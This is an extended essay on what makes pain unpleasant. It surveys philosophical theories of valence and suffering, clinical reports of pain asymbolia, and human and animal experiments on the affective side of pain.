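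Carruthers rejects reflexive imperativism, but he thinks its requirement that an unpleasant experience contain a command about itself may be easy to meet. The command could refer to the experience much as the word "this" refers to whatever a speaker is pointing at, so the creature would not need a concept of experience. Second-order caring could then be very simple. He also notes that snails can learn from good and bad outcomes. If so, snails would have a use for unpleasantness, according to Barlassina and Khan Hayward's own explanation of what it is for.

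### Carruthers on valence

Carruthers defends a broader form of evaluativism. In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers (2018) argues that valence may be a single natural kind, found in pains, pleasures, emotions, moods and desires, so one theory should cover them all. In *On Valence*, he defends the theory that negative valence represents something as bad for the creature's survival and reproduction, and that it does so in degrees and without concepts. He compares this with many animals' ability to perceive roughly how many things are in front of them without having a concept of number. An animal could likewise register a burn as very bad without having the concept "bad" or representing itself as being in pain.

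Carruthers's main argument is that valence guides learning and decisions because it carries information about value. If an apple tastes better than someone expected, her brain raises the value it has stored for apples. If she vomits the morning after eating chicken salad, she may be unable to eat chicken for weeks. Both processes require her brain to represent the food and its value, but she doesn't have to think about the experience of eating. He concludes that reflexive commands are unnecessary.

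He also argues that instructions to act should involve brain areas that plan movements or keep goals in mind, whereas signals of negative valence occur mostly in other areas, including the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. This is suggestive but not decisive, because "get less of this" does not specify a movement, and it is not obvious where the brain would store it. His example of a gruesome accident is stronger evidence. If seeing one produced the command "Less of me!", people should automatically look away, but it attracts their attention. An evaluativist can easily explain this, since it is useful to know about bad things. Barlassina and Khan Hayward could answer that a stronger motive, such as curiosity, overrides the command.

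Carruthers has more trouble explaining misery that isn't about anything in particular. He suggests that moods are about the world in general, so that a depressed person looks at a blue Mediterranean sky and thinks "Meh!" But he admits that failing to enjoy the sky is different from feeling bad.

A creature could have valence in Carruthers's sense and feel nothing. As an example of unconscious pleasure, the Brains Blog gives the signals that the gut sends to areas beneath the cortex when someone eats sugar or fat. A snail's nervous system might also represent a burn as very bad without the snail feeling anything. Carruthers's theory does not require self-awareness for valence, but showing which animals feel valence still requires a theory of consciousness.

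### Wanting the sensation to stop

Desire theories take the opposite approach and start with what the cook wants. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2007) starts from everyday links between pleasure and desire, and between pain and aversion. He defends the theory that a sensation is pleasant because the person wants to be having it. Likewise, the burning sensation is unpleasant because the cook wants, for its own sake, not to be having it. The phrase "for its own sake" excludes cases such as wanting a pleasant tune to stop because it is distracting.

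This easily explains why she takes a painkiller but, like Pitcher's view, it makes unpleasantness depend on second-order caring. A version of the theory in *Not Only a Messenger* avoids this. On that version, pain is unpleasant because it involves a frustrated attitude towards the condition of the body. The cook's attitude is towards her burnt hand.

The main objection to theories like Heathwood's is that they get the order of explanation wrong. If someone asks the cook why she wants the sensation to stop, she will say that it is unpleasant. But if its unpleasantness consists in her wanting it to stop, she has given no reason. The Brains Blog says the theory has things "exactly back to front", because to desire something is to represent it in a way that already includes pleasure.

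Richard Hall tried to explain why people dislike pain without mentioning its unpleasantness. Pain usually accompanies injury, so natural selection would favour animals that disliked it. People may also learn to dislike it by association, just as someone who has been sick from too much whisky may come to dislike the taste. Bain replies that Hall's explanations are equally compatible with the view that people dislike pain because it is unpleasant, since evolution and learning could have made it unpleasant.

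Bain also presents desire theorists with a dilemma about what a desire is. If the cook's desire is only a disposition to get rid of the sensation, it gives her no more reason to act than the man with the radios has. If it is an impression that the sensation is bad, then the sensation is bad because it seems bad, and the impression can never be mistaken. Bain doubts that such an impression would represent anything. A desire theorist can reply that some impressions about one's own mind make themselves true.

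Barlassina and Khan Hayward offer a counterexample. A celibate ascetic feels sexual arousal and wants it to end because he is committed to renouncing such pleasures, yet the arousal may be thoroughly pleasant. They expect Heathwood to reply that the ascetic has a further reason for his desire, so he does not want the arousal to end for its own sake. They find this standard too strict, since it would also mean that someone who wants a sensation because it is pleasant does not want it for its own sake.

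### Brady on suffering

Michael Brady bases a theory of suffering on the desire view. On Brady's definition, the cook suffers if and only if:

1. she has an unpleasant experience, consisting of a sensation and a desire that the sensation not be occurring;
2. she has an occurrent desire that this unpleasant experience not be occurring.

An occurrent desire is one active at the time, for example in directing the cook's attention or decisions. During a busy dinner service, the burn might be unpleasant without making her suffer, and she might start to suffer when she sits down. Distinguishing two desires also gives Brady a partial answer to the charge of getting things backwards. The cook can want the whole experience to stop because it is unpleasant, but her reason for wanting the bare sensation to stop remains unexplained.

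Jennifer Corns objects that young children and animals may be incapable of such complicated attitudes. She doubts that her one-year-old, who dislikes the noise of a lawnmower, can have a desire about her own desire not to hear it. In *Suffering as Experiential*, Brady (2022) replies that the desires that make an experience unpleasant need not be conscious. Desire theorists posit them to explain how unpleasantness motivates people and gives them reasons. The second condition requires only that the child can mind an unpleasant experience, and he thinks even one-year-olds mind unpleasant noises.

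Corns thinks suffering is a significant disruption of agency, meaning a being's capacity to act and function as the kind of agent it is. Many animals could suffer in this sense without having any attitude toward their experiences. Brady objects that falling in love can stop a person from eating, sleeping and thinking clearly, and still be blissful.

Brady's reply about the child would also apply to a dog that hates the lawnmower, but it is less clear that the dog meets his second condition. A dog that runs to the far end of the garden may want to get away from the machine, which is first-order caring, or it may want its unpleasant experience to end, and running away is consistent with either. The condition is easier to meet if the desire never has to appear in the dog's thoughts, but then it is also harder to tell whether the dog meets it. Whether the dog can have the desire depends largely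 on how it would have to represent its experience. If it only has to pick the experience out, in the simple way that Carruthers describes, many animals might be able to. If it needs the concept of an experience, most animals probably can't meet the condition, and neither can young babies. Brady's first condition already requires a desire about a sensation, so an animal that could not represent its sensations at all would fail both conditions, and on his account a burn would not be unpleasant to it.

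## Patients who feel pain without minding it, and experiments on human pain

If minding a pain is something more than having it, brain damage, surgery, a drug or a suggestion might remove the minding and leave the pain. Doctors have reported such cases for about a century, though many reports cover only a few patients. *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, rightly excludes people born unable to feel pain, since they have no pain to be indifferent to.

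### The case reports of pain asymbolia

In August 1927, a 73-year-old saleswoman known as Anna H. came to the psychiatric and neurological clinic of the University of Vienna after a stroke. In 1928, Paul Schilder and his pupil Erwin Stengel published her case as the first case of pain asymbolia. Jahn and Steinberg (2020) retell it in *Die Schmerzasymbolie*. The examiners pricked, struck and pinched her all over her body, including her tongue, and held a flame to her finger. They also blew a shrill whistle beside her ear and burned a magnesium wire in front of her eyes. She noticed all of this and seemed interested, but at most she jerked a limb briefly or rubbed the spot. She lifted her skirt to offer them a place on her thigh that they had already pricked, stayed friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer, and injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of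 curiosity.

When the examiners asked whether it hurt, she said it did, but she also said "Ow, that did me good!" and thanked them for hurting her so much. The stroke had also impaired her speech and her control of deliberate movements. She died three months later, and the autopsy found damage in the left parietal lobe that reached into an area needed for understanding speech. Schilder concluded that the raw material of her perception was intact but its higher stages had failed.

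By 1930 Schilder had collected eleven cases in Vienna and New York, with causes that included strokes, tumours, syphilis and head injuries. One 44-year-old woman complained of pain when someone pricked her finger, but she smiled and held out her other fingers. Some patients recovered. Schilder thought the condition was common, but *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases. Jahn and Steinberg suggest that he may have seen what he was looking for, or that doctors who have never heard of asymbolia may be overlooking it.

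The best-tested patients are the six in *Asymbolia for pain* by Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988). All six had brain damage that included the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the side of the brain. The damage was on the left in four patients and on the right in two. According to Griffith and Kind, the study included only patients who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia or history of psychiatric illness, and could still perceive pain. The tests included pinpricks, painful heat, heavy pressure and bending the joints too far. The patients did not groan or get angry, and some laughed. *Pain suffering and the self* adds that five of the six ignored verbal threats. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and some suffered serious injuries outside the laboratory.

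Berthier and colleagues also measured how strong a stimulus had to be before three of these patients called it painful, and before they called it intolerable. The patients first called it painful at an average of 5.1 milliamperes, about 31% higher than the average of 3.9 for five people without the condition. Supporters of the usual reading treat this result as evidence that asymbolic patients detect pain normally, but with so few people, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The range between painful and intolerable was more than 600% larger in the patients, which is much more striking because it suggests that they recognised pain at roughly the usual point and then put up with far more of it.

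### Whether they were in pain

Griffith and Kind think asymbolic patients may not feel pain at all. When an examiner pricked Anna H.'s hand and asked if it hurt, she said it did but that she didn't know what it was. She touched her chest and wondered whether her heart hurt. Griffith and Kind point out that the question was leading and that she put the pain in the wrong place. Two patients in Schilder and Stengel's 1931 paper remembered that someone had inflicted pain on them but said they had not felt it. Two patients whom Rubins and Friedman described in 1948 insisted that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood.

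The bodily signs vary too. Bain reports that the heart rate and sweating of Berthier's patients rose normally in response to painful stimuli, but that none of them grimaced. Jahn and Steinberg report the opposite pattern in Anna H., whose face changed as it does in ordinary pain, though the examiners found none of the usual changes in her pupils or heart rate. The word "asymbolia" may therefore cover several conditions, only some of which involve pain.

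Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that pain asymbolia is rare and the reports are ambiguous, but think Griffith and Kind infer too much from this. In neuropsychology, a single well-documented patient can show that two abilities are separable, even if many other patients have lost both. Some asymbolic patients have no trouble with language and call what they feel pain. Nearly all the patients acknowledged pain in at least one test, and people whose pain had changed so much might well be unsure how to describe it. Duval and Klein suggest that those who never acknowledged pain did not have asymbolia.

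This last suggestion is reasonable, but if doctors diagnose asymbolia only in people who say they are in pain, the diagnosis cannot also be evidence that the condition leaves pain intact. That evidence has to come from the few patients who described their experience clearly. Their reports make it likely, though far from certain, that people can feel pain without minding it.

### What asymbolic patients have lost

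Nikola Grahek, whose book brought asymbolia to philosophers' attention, held that these patients have pain without its unpleasantness. Klein holds that the change is in the patients, who no longer care about their bodies. Bain compares the two readings to different failures of a security system. On Grahek's reading, the system detects the intruder but the alarm never sounds, while on Klein's the alarm sounds but nobody responds.

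The patients also respond abnormally to threats, although Grahek's account predicts abnormal responses only to pain. They let people come at them with hammers and needles. In 1940, Hemphill and Stengel described a patient who recognised the horn of an approaching lorry, did nothing about it, and was nearly run over. A supporter of Grahek could say that the damage cut all the senses off from the brain's emotional systems, so that the sight of a hammer had no more effect than a pinprick. Bain replies that this would not explain why patients also ignored a spoken warning that someone was about to hurt them. A lack of fear of pain cannot explain why the patients ignore threats either, since people who have never felt pain still try to avoid injury.

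Klein's reading predicts this neglect of danger, whether the patient feels, sees or hears about it. He compares the patients to someone who hears a police officer shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and doesn't realise that the order is for them. Klein and Duval (2023) note in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* that Schilder himself later wrote that one could speak of an "asymbolia for danger". But brain damage often destroys neighbouring regions together, so the patients may have two separate problems, one with pain and one with danger, just as many of them also have a speech problem that nobody takes to be part of pain.

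Bain raises a different objection to Klein. If a burn still feels awful to these patients, it is hard to see why merely not caring about their hand would make them leave it in the flame. Berthier's patients also reported nothing unpleasant. Bain therefore combines the two readings, proposing that the pain isn't unpleasant because the patients don't care about their bodies. He compares this with two people watching a rock fall towards a vase. Both see the danger, but only the one who cares about the vase is afraid. Likewise, an asymbolic patient can feel that her hand is being damaged without the damage seeming bad to her.

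This reading predicts both the missing unpleasantness and the neglect of danger, so it fits the reports better than Grahek's or Klein's. However, Schilder and Stengel noticed that their patient felt thirsty and drank, which is a problem for this reading. Bain answers that she may have stopped caring about damage to her body but still cared about its needs. That is possible, but nothing else in the reports supports this distinction, which Bain introduces to deal with this case.

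None of the three readings predicts that patients will seek out pain. Indifference would explain why Anna H. kept still when someone pricked her, but not why she pricked herself. Schilder considered whether his patients found pain both good and bad, or even pleasant. In a similar objection to Klein, Griffith and Kind suggest that the pain may now command the patient to expose the body to harm. If either suggestion is right, some of these patients still cared about what they felt and had started to like it. Curiosity or a wish to please the doctors might explain the same behaviour, and the reports give too little detail to decide.

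In *Pain and Bodily Care* (2015), the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont challenges Klein and Bain by asking whose body a person has to care about. After brain damage, some people deny that one of their limbs belongs to them, yet they can still feel pain in it. If pain is unpleasant only when a person cares about the body part as their own, such a limb should not hurt in the ordinary way. Klein and Bain could reply that the person need only care about the body they have, whether or not they recognise it as theirs. The case reports of asymbolia do not test this reply, because the examiners were not looking for the difference between these two kinds of concern.

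In a 2020 paper, Philip Gerrans treats asymbolia as a form of depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves. Some depersonalised patients describe pain in ways that fit this view. In 1928 the psychologist Pierre Janet quoted one who said that his arm felt like withdrawing, but that "it was a pain that did not reach the soul". Another patient, described in 1907, said that a pinprick felt as if it were happening to someone else. Klein and Duval, who quote both patients, also see a link between depersonalisation and asymbolia.

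If asymbolia is depersonalisation, the patients should say that their pain seems distant or not quite theirs, but the best-known asymbolic patients say that it hurts and doesn't matter. Depersonalised people also tend to behave normally and complain that they feel too little, whereas Berthier's patients behaved very abnormally and did not seem concerned. The comparison still has some value because depersonalisation is much more common, which would give researchers far more people to study. Duval and Klein cite an estimate that up to 70% of people have at least one episode of it.

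These readings differ on what minding depends on, but none of them makes it depend on reflection. The care Bain describes is first-order, so animals could have it. Gerrans's reading involves a self, but sensing that a hurt foot is one's own may not require thought. Theories like Heathwood's, which make minding second-order, can say that asymbolic patients do not want the sensation to stop, but they don't explain why the patients also ignore a lorry.

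### Operations and opioids

In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons treated some chronic pain with prefrontal lobotomy, which cuts connections between the front of the brain and other regions. Bain suggests that the operation made patients less anxious about their chronic pain without making it less unpleasant. That would explain why they said they no longer minded it but still winced at new pains, which asymbolic patients seldom do. On this view, lobotomy patients and asymbolic patients had lost different things, though both might say that a pain didn't bother them.

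Cingulotomy is a smaller operation on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain. Surgeons turned to it after doctors in the early 1950s described patients with large injuries that included this region. Those patients were markedly indifferent to pain, but they also hardly moved or spoke, so their indifference may not have been specific to pain. After cingulotomy, most patients still felt pain but were less distressed by it. The surgeons Foltz and White put "relief" in quotation marks in the title of their 1962 report.

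Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, review the evidence on cingulotomy and find most of it poor. The early studies had no proper control groups and didn't measure how patients responded to a standard painful stimulus. In a later study, most patients reported a mild improvement after a year and dwelt on their pain less, but they still had considerable pain. Only two studies tested patients with painful heat or cold after the operation, and in both, the patients rated it more intense and more unpleasant than before. Cingulotomy may therefore reduce worry about long-lasting pain, much as lobotomy seems to, without making a burn less unpleasant.

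Before Grahek's book, morphine was the standard philosophical example of pain without minding. Patients often report that for a while after a dose, they still feel their pain but it no longer bothers them. Duval and Klein say, anecdotally, that such reports are common in emergency rooms. The effect is brief and ethically difficult to study, and the evidence for it comes from people who are, as Duval and Klein put it, "very, very high on morphine". In 1979, a controlled experiment by Gracely, Dubner and McGrath found nearly the reverse with another opioid, fentanyl. The drug reduced the intensity of the pain volunteers felt when their tooth pulp was electrically stimulated, but not its unpleasantness. A brief shock in a laboratory is unlike the pain of a broken leg, so opioids may still make lasting pain bother people less, as patients describe. But the experiment is a reason not to assume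 that opioids work mainly by stopping people from minding pain.

### Changing unpleasantness by hypnosis

Experiments on healthy volunteers can avoid several of these problems, since the volunteers have no brain damage and can use a rating scale. In an experiment published in 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised a small group of volunteers and put one of their hands in painfully hot water, at about 47°C. They sometimes suggested that the water would feel more unpleasant, and sometimes that it would feel less so. The volunteers rated the pain's intensity and unpleasantness separately. Their unpleasantness ratings changed as suggested, while their intensity ratings stayed about the same. Brain scans showed that activity rose and fell with unpleasantness in the anterior cingulate cortex, but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps to register where and how strongly something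 touches the body.

In 1999, the same group tested suggestions about intensity, which changed ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness. People could find a pain less unpleasant without it feeling weaker, but when a pain felt weaker, it usually bothered them less too. In 2001, members of the group reported that suggestions about intensity changed activity in the somatosensory cortex, which makes it less likely that the earlier scans had missed changes there.

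A hypnotised volunteer who is told that the water will feel less unpleasant may give a lower rating just to please the experimenter. The scans make this less likely but do not rule it out. They also do not show that the anterior cingulate produces unpleasantness, since it could be active because it responds to unpleasantness or helps to control it. The anterior cingulate and the insula are also active when people grieve or are excluded by others.

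Feinstein and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a patient they call Roger. At 28, he had a brain infection that destroyed 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, 90% of his insula and all of his amygdala, on both sides. If people need these structures to mind pain, Roger should have minded it very little. At 55, he put his hand in 0°C water on four days, rating the pain's intensity on two of them and its unpleasantness on the other two. His ratings reached the top of the scale in three trials and 8.7 out of 10 in the fourth. He kept his hand in the water for an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His ratings of unpleasantness tended to peak sooner than his ratings of intensity.

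The comparison is imperfect because the healthy men were 29 years old on average, and because Roger's amnesia was so severe that the experimenters had to repeat the instructions every 30 seconds, so he may have forgotten that they wanted him to hold on. But neither weakness explains how someone without these structures could find cold water extremely unpleasant. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the structures are not necessary for suffering from pain and may help to limit it.

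Roger's case also challenges the usual account of asymbolia, which attributes it to insula damage. Feinstein and colleagues write that nobody had replicated Berthier's finding, and that damage to the back of the insula and the area above it can cause agonising pain. Two differences might reconcile the cases. Berthier's patients were still in the acute phase after their strokes, whereas Roger's brain had had 27 years to adapt. The damage in Berthier's patients also often extended into nearby areas that Roger had largely kept, at least on the left. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a more recent review, still links asymbolia to the insula in some cases, but adds that pain disorders seem to involve networks more than single sites. Even if Grahek was right about what asymbolia is, minding pain does not seem to depend on a single place in the brain.

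### Unpleasantness without a recognisable pain

*Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* describes a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the part of the right hemisphere that receives sensations from the left side of the body. Ploner and colleagues stimulated his skin with a laser. As Grahek retells the case, strong pulses to the left hand gave him a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and he wanted to avoid it. He could not say what kind of feeling it was, and he rejected every word on a list the researchers offered him, which included "hot", "burning", "touch" and "slight pain".

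If this man felt only unpleasantness, his case completes Grahek's argument. Asymbolic patients would have the sensation without the unpleasantness and he would have the reverse, so neither could simply be a weaker form of the other. But Duval and Klein report that many readers think he had an ordinary pain that he could not locate well. A feeling somewhere in the left arm does have a rough location. He may also have had a faint sensation so unfamiliar that none of the words suited it. The case makes it more plausible that a creature with very crude bodily sensations could feel bad, as Birch speculates about sharks. But it is the only case of its kind in Grahek's argument, so it cannot support much more than that.

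### Reactions to faces that nobody noticed

All these studies rely on what people say about their feelings. Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger looked for emotional reactions that people could not report. In experiments published in 2005, they showed students a happy or an angry face for 16 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, followed by a neutral face that the students had to judge as male or female. The students then poured themselves a fruit-flavoured drink. Thirsty students poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but students who were not thirsty showed no such effect. In a second experiment, thirsty students who had been shown happy faces were willing to pay more for the drink. The faces did not change how the students said they felt.

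Each experiment tested only a few dozen students. In 2018, Winkielman and Gogolushko again found that briefly shown faces influenced how much people consumed, though a replication from a separate laboratory would be more convincing. Winkielman and Berridge interpret such results as evidence of unconscious emotion, meaning a positive or negative reaction that changes behaviour without being felt. A sceptic could say that the students felt a change in mood too small to show up on a rating scale, or that they felt it but paid no attention to it. The experiments show that the students did not notice the faces, but it is harder to show that they felt nothing.

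On either interpretation, a face could change how much the students wanted a drink without their having to think about their own state. If they felt a slight change in mood, it influenced them even though they didn't report it. If they felt nothing, then a simple evaluative process can guide behaviour without experience, so an animal's approach to food or retreat from danger is weaker evidence of feeling than it seems.

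### Whether the patients had lost a kind of thought

Patients with asymbolia feel pain but don't flinch or pull their hands away, which people normally do before they have had time to judge anything. Someone who thinks that minding pain requires reflection might say these patients have lost the judgement that the pain matters, but the missing reactions look more like the loss of a basic affective process. Patients who stopped dwelling on their chronic pain after a lobotomy or a cingulotomy do seem to have lost something closer to reflection, yet many of them could still find a new pain unpleasant.

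Problems with language do not explain the loss either. Many asymbolic patients have aphasia, but most people with aphasia mind pain as much as anyone. Schilder also saw patients whose asymbolia and aphasia did not improve or worsen together. Minding pain does not seem to need much memory, since Roger could hardly form new memories and still found the pain extremely unpleasant.

However, all these people could think, and Roger's ability to reflect on his own mind was normal, so their cases cannot show that a creature with no thoughts about itself would mind a burn. Minding pain might require some very simple representation of one's own state, and asymbolia might be the loss of that representation. To test this, researchers need subjects who never had the more complex cognitive abilities, or who have lost nearly all of them.

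## Experiments on animals and observations of infants

Rats, octopuses and newborn babies cannot say whether they mind being hurt, so researchers have to work it out from what they do.

Pulling away from something harmful is poor evidence of pain, because the spinal cord can produce the movement alone. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* points out that even in people, some conditions change how much pain they report without changing their reflexes, and others change their reflexes without changing the pain they report. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* lists better signs, following the biologist Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues. An animal in pain might protect the injured part afterwards, avoid the place where it was hurt, take a painkiller, or give something up to get one.

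Learning to avoid harm is not enough to show feeling either. In *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord* (1998), Grau, Barstow and Joynes cut the spinal cords of rats and then shocked one hind leg whenever it hung down. The rats learned to hold the leg up, although no signal could pass between it and the brain. Other rats, which received the same shocks regardless of leg position, did not learn. Few people think that the lower end of a spinal cord suffers. The fruit flies described in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* avoided a smell after a single pairing with electric shock and still remembered it a day later. That is more impressive than what the rats did, but a process without feeling might explain it too.

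### Rodents that notice an injury and do not avoid it

In *The affective component of pain in rodents*, Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001) injected formalin, an irritant, into rats' hind paws while each rat was in a distinctive compartment. They recorded how the rats reacted at the time and whether they later avoided the compartment. Rats with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex avoided the compartment less than intact rats did, but their immediate reactions were the same. Damage further back in the cingulate did not reduce avoidance.

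*Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* reports a similar experiment. Rats given a sham operation spent about 305 seconds in the compartment before the injection and 184 seconds on the day after training. Rats with cingulate damage spent 316 seconds there before and 365 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* reports the same pattern in mice.

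The injury may still have registered with these animals but stopped being unpleasant, which is how Grahek understood asymbolia. They may instead have only become worse at learning about places, but a 2026 review, *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, gives a reason to doubt this. When researchers destroyed the cells in the same region that have mu-opioid receptors, on which morphine acts, rats no longer learned to prefer a place where their pain had been relieved, but they still learned to prefer one where they had been given cocaine.

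*The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) describes a test that relies less on long-term memory. Rats normally prefer the dark. The experimenters made one hind paw sore, then prodded that paw whenever the rat was in the dark half of a box and the healthy paw whenever it was in the light half. Uninjured rats spent 20 to 40% of their time in the light, and injured rats 60 to 100%. After cingulate damage, rats with an injured nerve spent about 30% of their time in the light, down from 60–65%, even though the paw was as sensitive to touch as before. Damage to the somatosensory cortex made the paw less sensitive, but the rats still left the dark.

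That is good evidence that different parts of the brain control the two kinds of response, but weaker evidence that the anterior cingulate makes pain unpleasant. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* cites a finding that cingulate damage prevents rats from learning to avoid a place linked with formalin, but not one linked with electric shock. So rats with this damage can still learn to avoid places, and they may still mind some pains. There is reason to expect the same of people, because Roger found icy water extremely unpleasant without his anterior cingulate.

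Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, fixed tiny microscopes to the heads of nine mice and watched cells in the basolateral amygdala. About 24% of the active cells responded to painful heat, cold or pinpricks. Many of these also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste or a loud noise, but about 6% of all the cells responded only to painful stimuli.

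The team then used a genetic method to mark the cells that were active during pinpricks, so that a drug could silence them. Mice with silenced cells still noticed painful stimuli and pulled their paws away, but they attended to the paw less and made fewer attempts to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, untreated mice soon learned to stay near the middle, while mice with silenced cells visited the ends more often and stayed there longer. The treatment had not made them generally calm or sluggish, since they were as anxious as before on a raised maze and as keen on sugar. The drug also did not change the pain behaviour of mice without the genetic change.

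A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the cells drive protective behaviour without any feeling. Corder and colleagues go further, writing that the cells encode unpleasantness, but they concede that the activity of these cells alone cannot account for the whole experience of pain.

In *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, Oswell, Rogers and colleagues (2025) add a link to human experience by using morphine. On a hot plate, mice normally started licking their paws about a second after first pulling them away. A low dose of morphine lengthened this delay to about seven seconds but left the withdrawal reflexes unchanged. This added delay disappeared in mice that lacked most of the opioid receptors in their anterior cingulate. When the team silenced the cingulate cells that carry these receptors, mice with a nerve injury licked the injured limb less, and the effect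 had not worn off after a week of daily treatment.

Oswell and colleagues count licking as a sign of affect, while *GABAergic cell transplants* counts the licking that follows formalin as a measure of sensation. On either interpretation, repeatedly licking a sore paw is more than a reflex and looks like concern for the paw. The rats and mice with cingulate damage may therefore have kept some first-order caring and lost only what would have taught them to stay away.

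Work published in 2026 makes a neat division between sensory and affective systems less likely. In *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied cells that run from the prefrontal cortex to the thalamus in male mice, and concluded that the circuit affects both dimensions of pain. *The medial orbitofrontal cortex mediates neuropathic pain and anxiodepressive-like behaviors* reports that silencing another pathway made mice with a nerve injury less sensitive to touch and heat, but no less anxious or passive. This result does not show that their pain was still as unpleasant, because anxiety is different from the unpleasantness of pain.

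### Choosing relief

An animal with an injured nerve may be in pain when nothing is touching it. King, Vera-Portocarrero and colleagues (2009), in *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain*, found a way to test this in rats. If a rat comes to like the place where it received a painkiller that is not enjoyable in itself, the drug has probably relieved something the rat disliked.

*Spinal TRPA1 Contributes to the Mechanical Hypersensitivity Effect Induced by Netrin-1* describes a later version of the procedure. On two consecutive days, each rat had a saline injection in the morning and spent half an hour in one chamber. Four hours later it had an injection of the painkiller clonidine near the spinal cord and spent half an hour in a chamber with a different floor and different walls. The rat was then tested to see which chamber it chose when it could move freely. In King and colleagues'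 experiments, rats with a nerve injury came to prefer the chamber linked with relief, and healthy rats did not. Adenosine, a drug that made the injured paw less sensitive to touch, did not produce a preference, so reduced sensitivity to touch alone does not explain the injured rats' choice.

Oswell and colleagues got a similar result without a painkiller. Whenever a mouse entered one of two chambers, a light switched off the pain-responsive opioid cells in its cingulate. Over seven daily sessions, mice with a nerve injury spent more and more time in that chamber, and they still preferred it when the light no longer came on. Healthy mice showed no preference for either chamber.

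The method does not always detect a preference. In *Cingulate Alpha-2A Adrenoceptors Mediate the Effects of Clonidine on Spontaneous Pain*, clonidine made injured mice less sensitive to touch two weeks after the injury, but the ten mice in the test did not come to prefer the chamber linked with the drug. They may have had no continuing pain by then, or too little relief to notice, so a null result like this can't show that an animal feels nothing.

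In a setting closer to ordinary life, Danbury and colleagues (*Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, 2000) taught lame and sound chickens to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. When the birds could eat from both, the lame ones ate more of the drugged feed than the sound ones did, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share it took. The drug also helped lame birds walk. A taste for the drugged feed would not explain why the lamest birds ate the most of it. But animals short of a vitamin can also learn to prefer food that contains it, so the chickens might have learned that one colour of feed improved their physical condition, without feeling any pain. King and colleagues' design is less open to this objection because their rats learned about a place rather than a food.

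*In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes a similar test, in which injured honeybees could drink plain sugar solution or sugar solution with morphine. Bees with a clip squeezing one leg took no more morphine than other bees. Bees that had lost the end of a leg drank more of both solutions but showed no greater preference for the one with morphine. These results would be evidence against pain in bees if morphine relieved their pain, but nobody has established that it does. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, found that crabs injected with acid rubbed a leg and held it off the floor, and that some shed the leg. Morphine did not reduce these responses, though it changed the crabs' behaviour in other ways.

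Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, applied the avoidance test and the relief test to pygmy octopuses. She first identified which of two patterned chambers each octopus preferred. The next day she injected weak acetic acid into one arm of eight octopuses under light sedation, let them recover, and then confined them in the chamber they preferred. Some hours later they avoided it. Seven octopuses injected with only salt water did not change their preference. In a second experiment, octopuses injected with acid came to prefer the chamber where they had been placed after receiving lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Lidocaine had no such effect on octopuses that had received no acid.

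The octopuses injected with acid also groomed the injection site with their beaks throughout their twenty minutes of confinement and stripped off a small patch of skin. Crook recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain and found that acid caused more than half an hour of activity, which lidocaine quickly stopped.

This experiment is persuasive because the octopus was injected elsewhere, at least a quarter of an hour before it entered the chamber, so whatever it learned to avoid must have been a state it was still in. The groups were small, and an unfelt alarm signal could in principle last as long as pain and train the animal just as well. But such a signal could also explain the rats' behavior, so people who accept felt pain in rats on this kind of evidence need a reason to treat the octopus differently. The octopus's brain evolved separately and has a very different layout,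 which is some reason for caution.

### What an animal will put up with

People put up with a painful walk to reach a meal if they are hungry enough. *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (2009), by Elwood and Appel, tested whether hermit crabs make a similar trade-off. Hermit crabs live in the empty shells of sea snails and prefer some kinds to others. Elwood and Appel gave the crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs left, but fewer left shells of the kind they preferred. Most stayed. When these crabs were later offered another shell, those that had been shocked approached it sooner, inspected it for less time and were more likely to move in than those that had not. In a related experiment by the same researchers, cited in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022), it took a higher voltage to drive crabs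 out of a better shell.

A reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell, and it would not change how a crab looked for a new shell afterwards. Still, a crab could weigh two signals against each other without feeling either. Even the roundworm *C. elegans* will cross a barrier of toxic copper to reach an attractive smell, and it crosses more readily when there is less copper. If such trade-offs are enough for pain, then pain is very widespread; otherwise, they can only be part of the case for pain in crabs.

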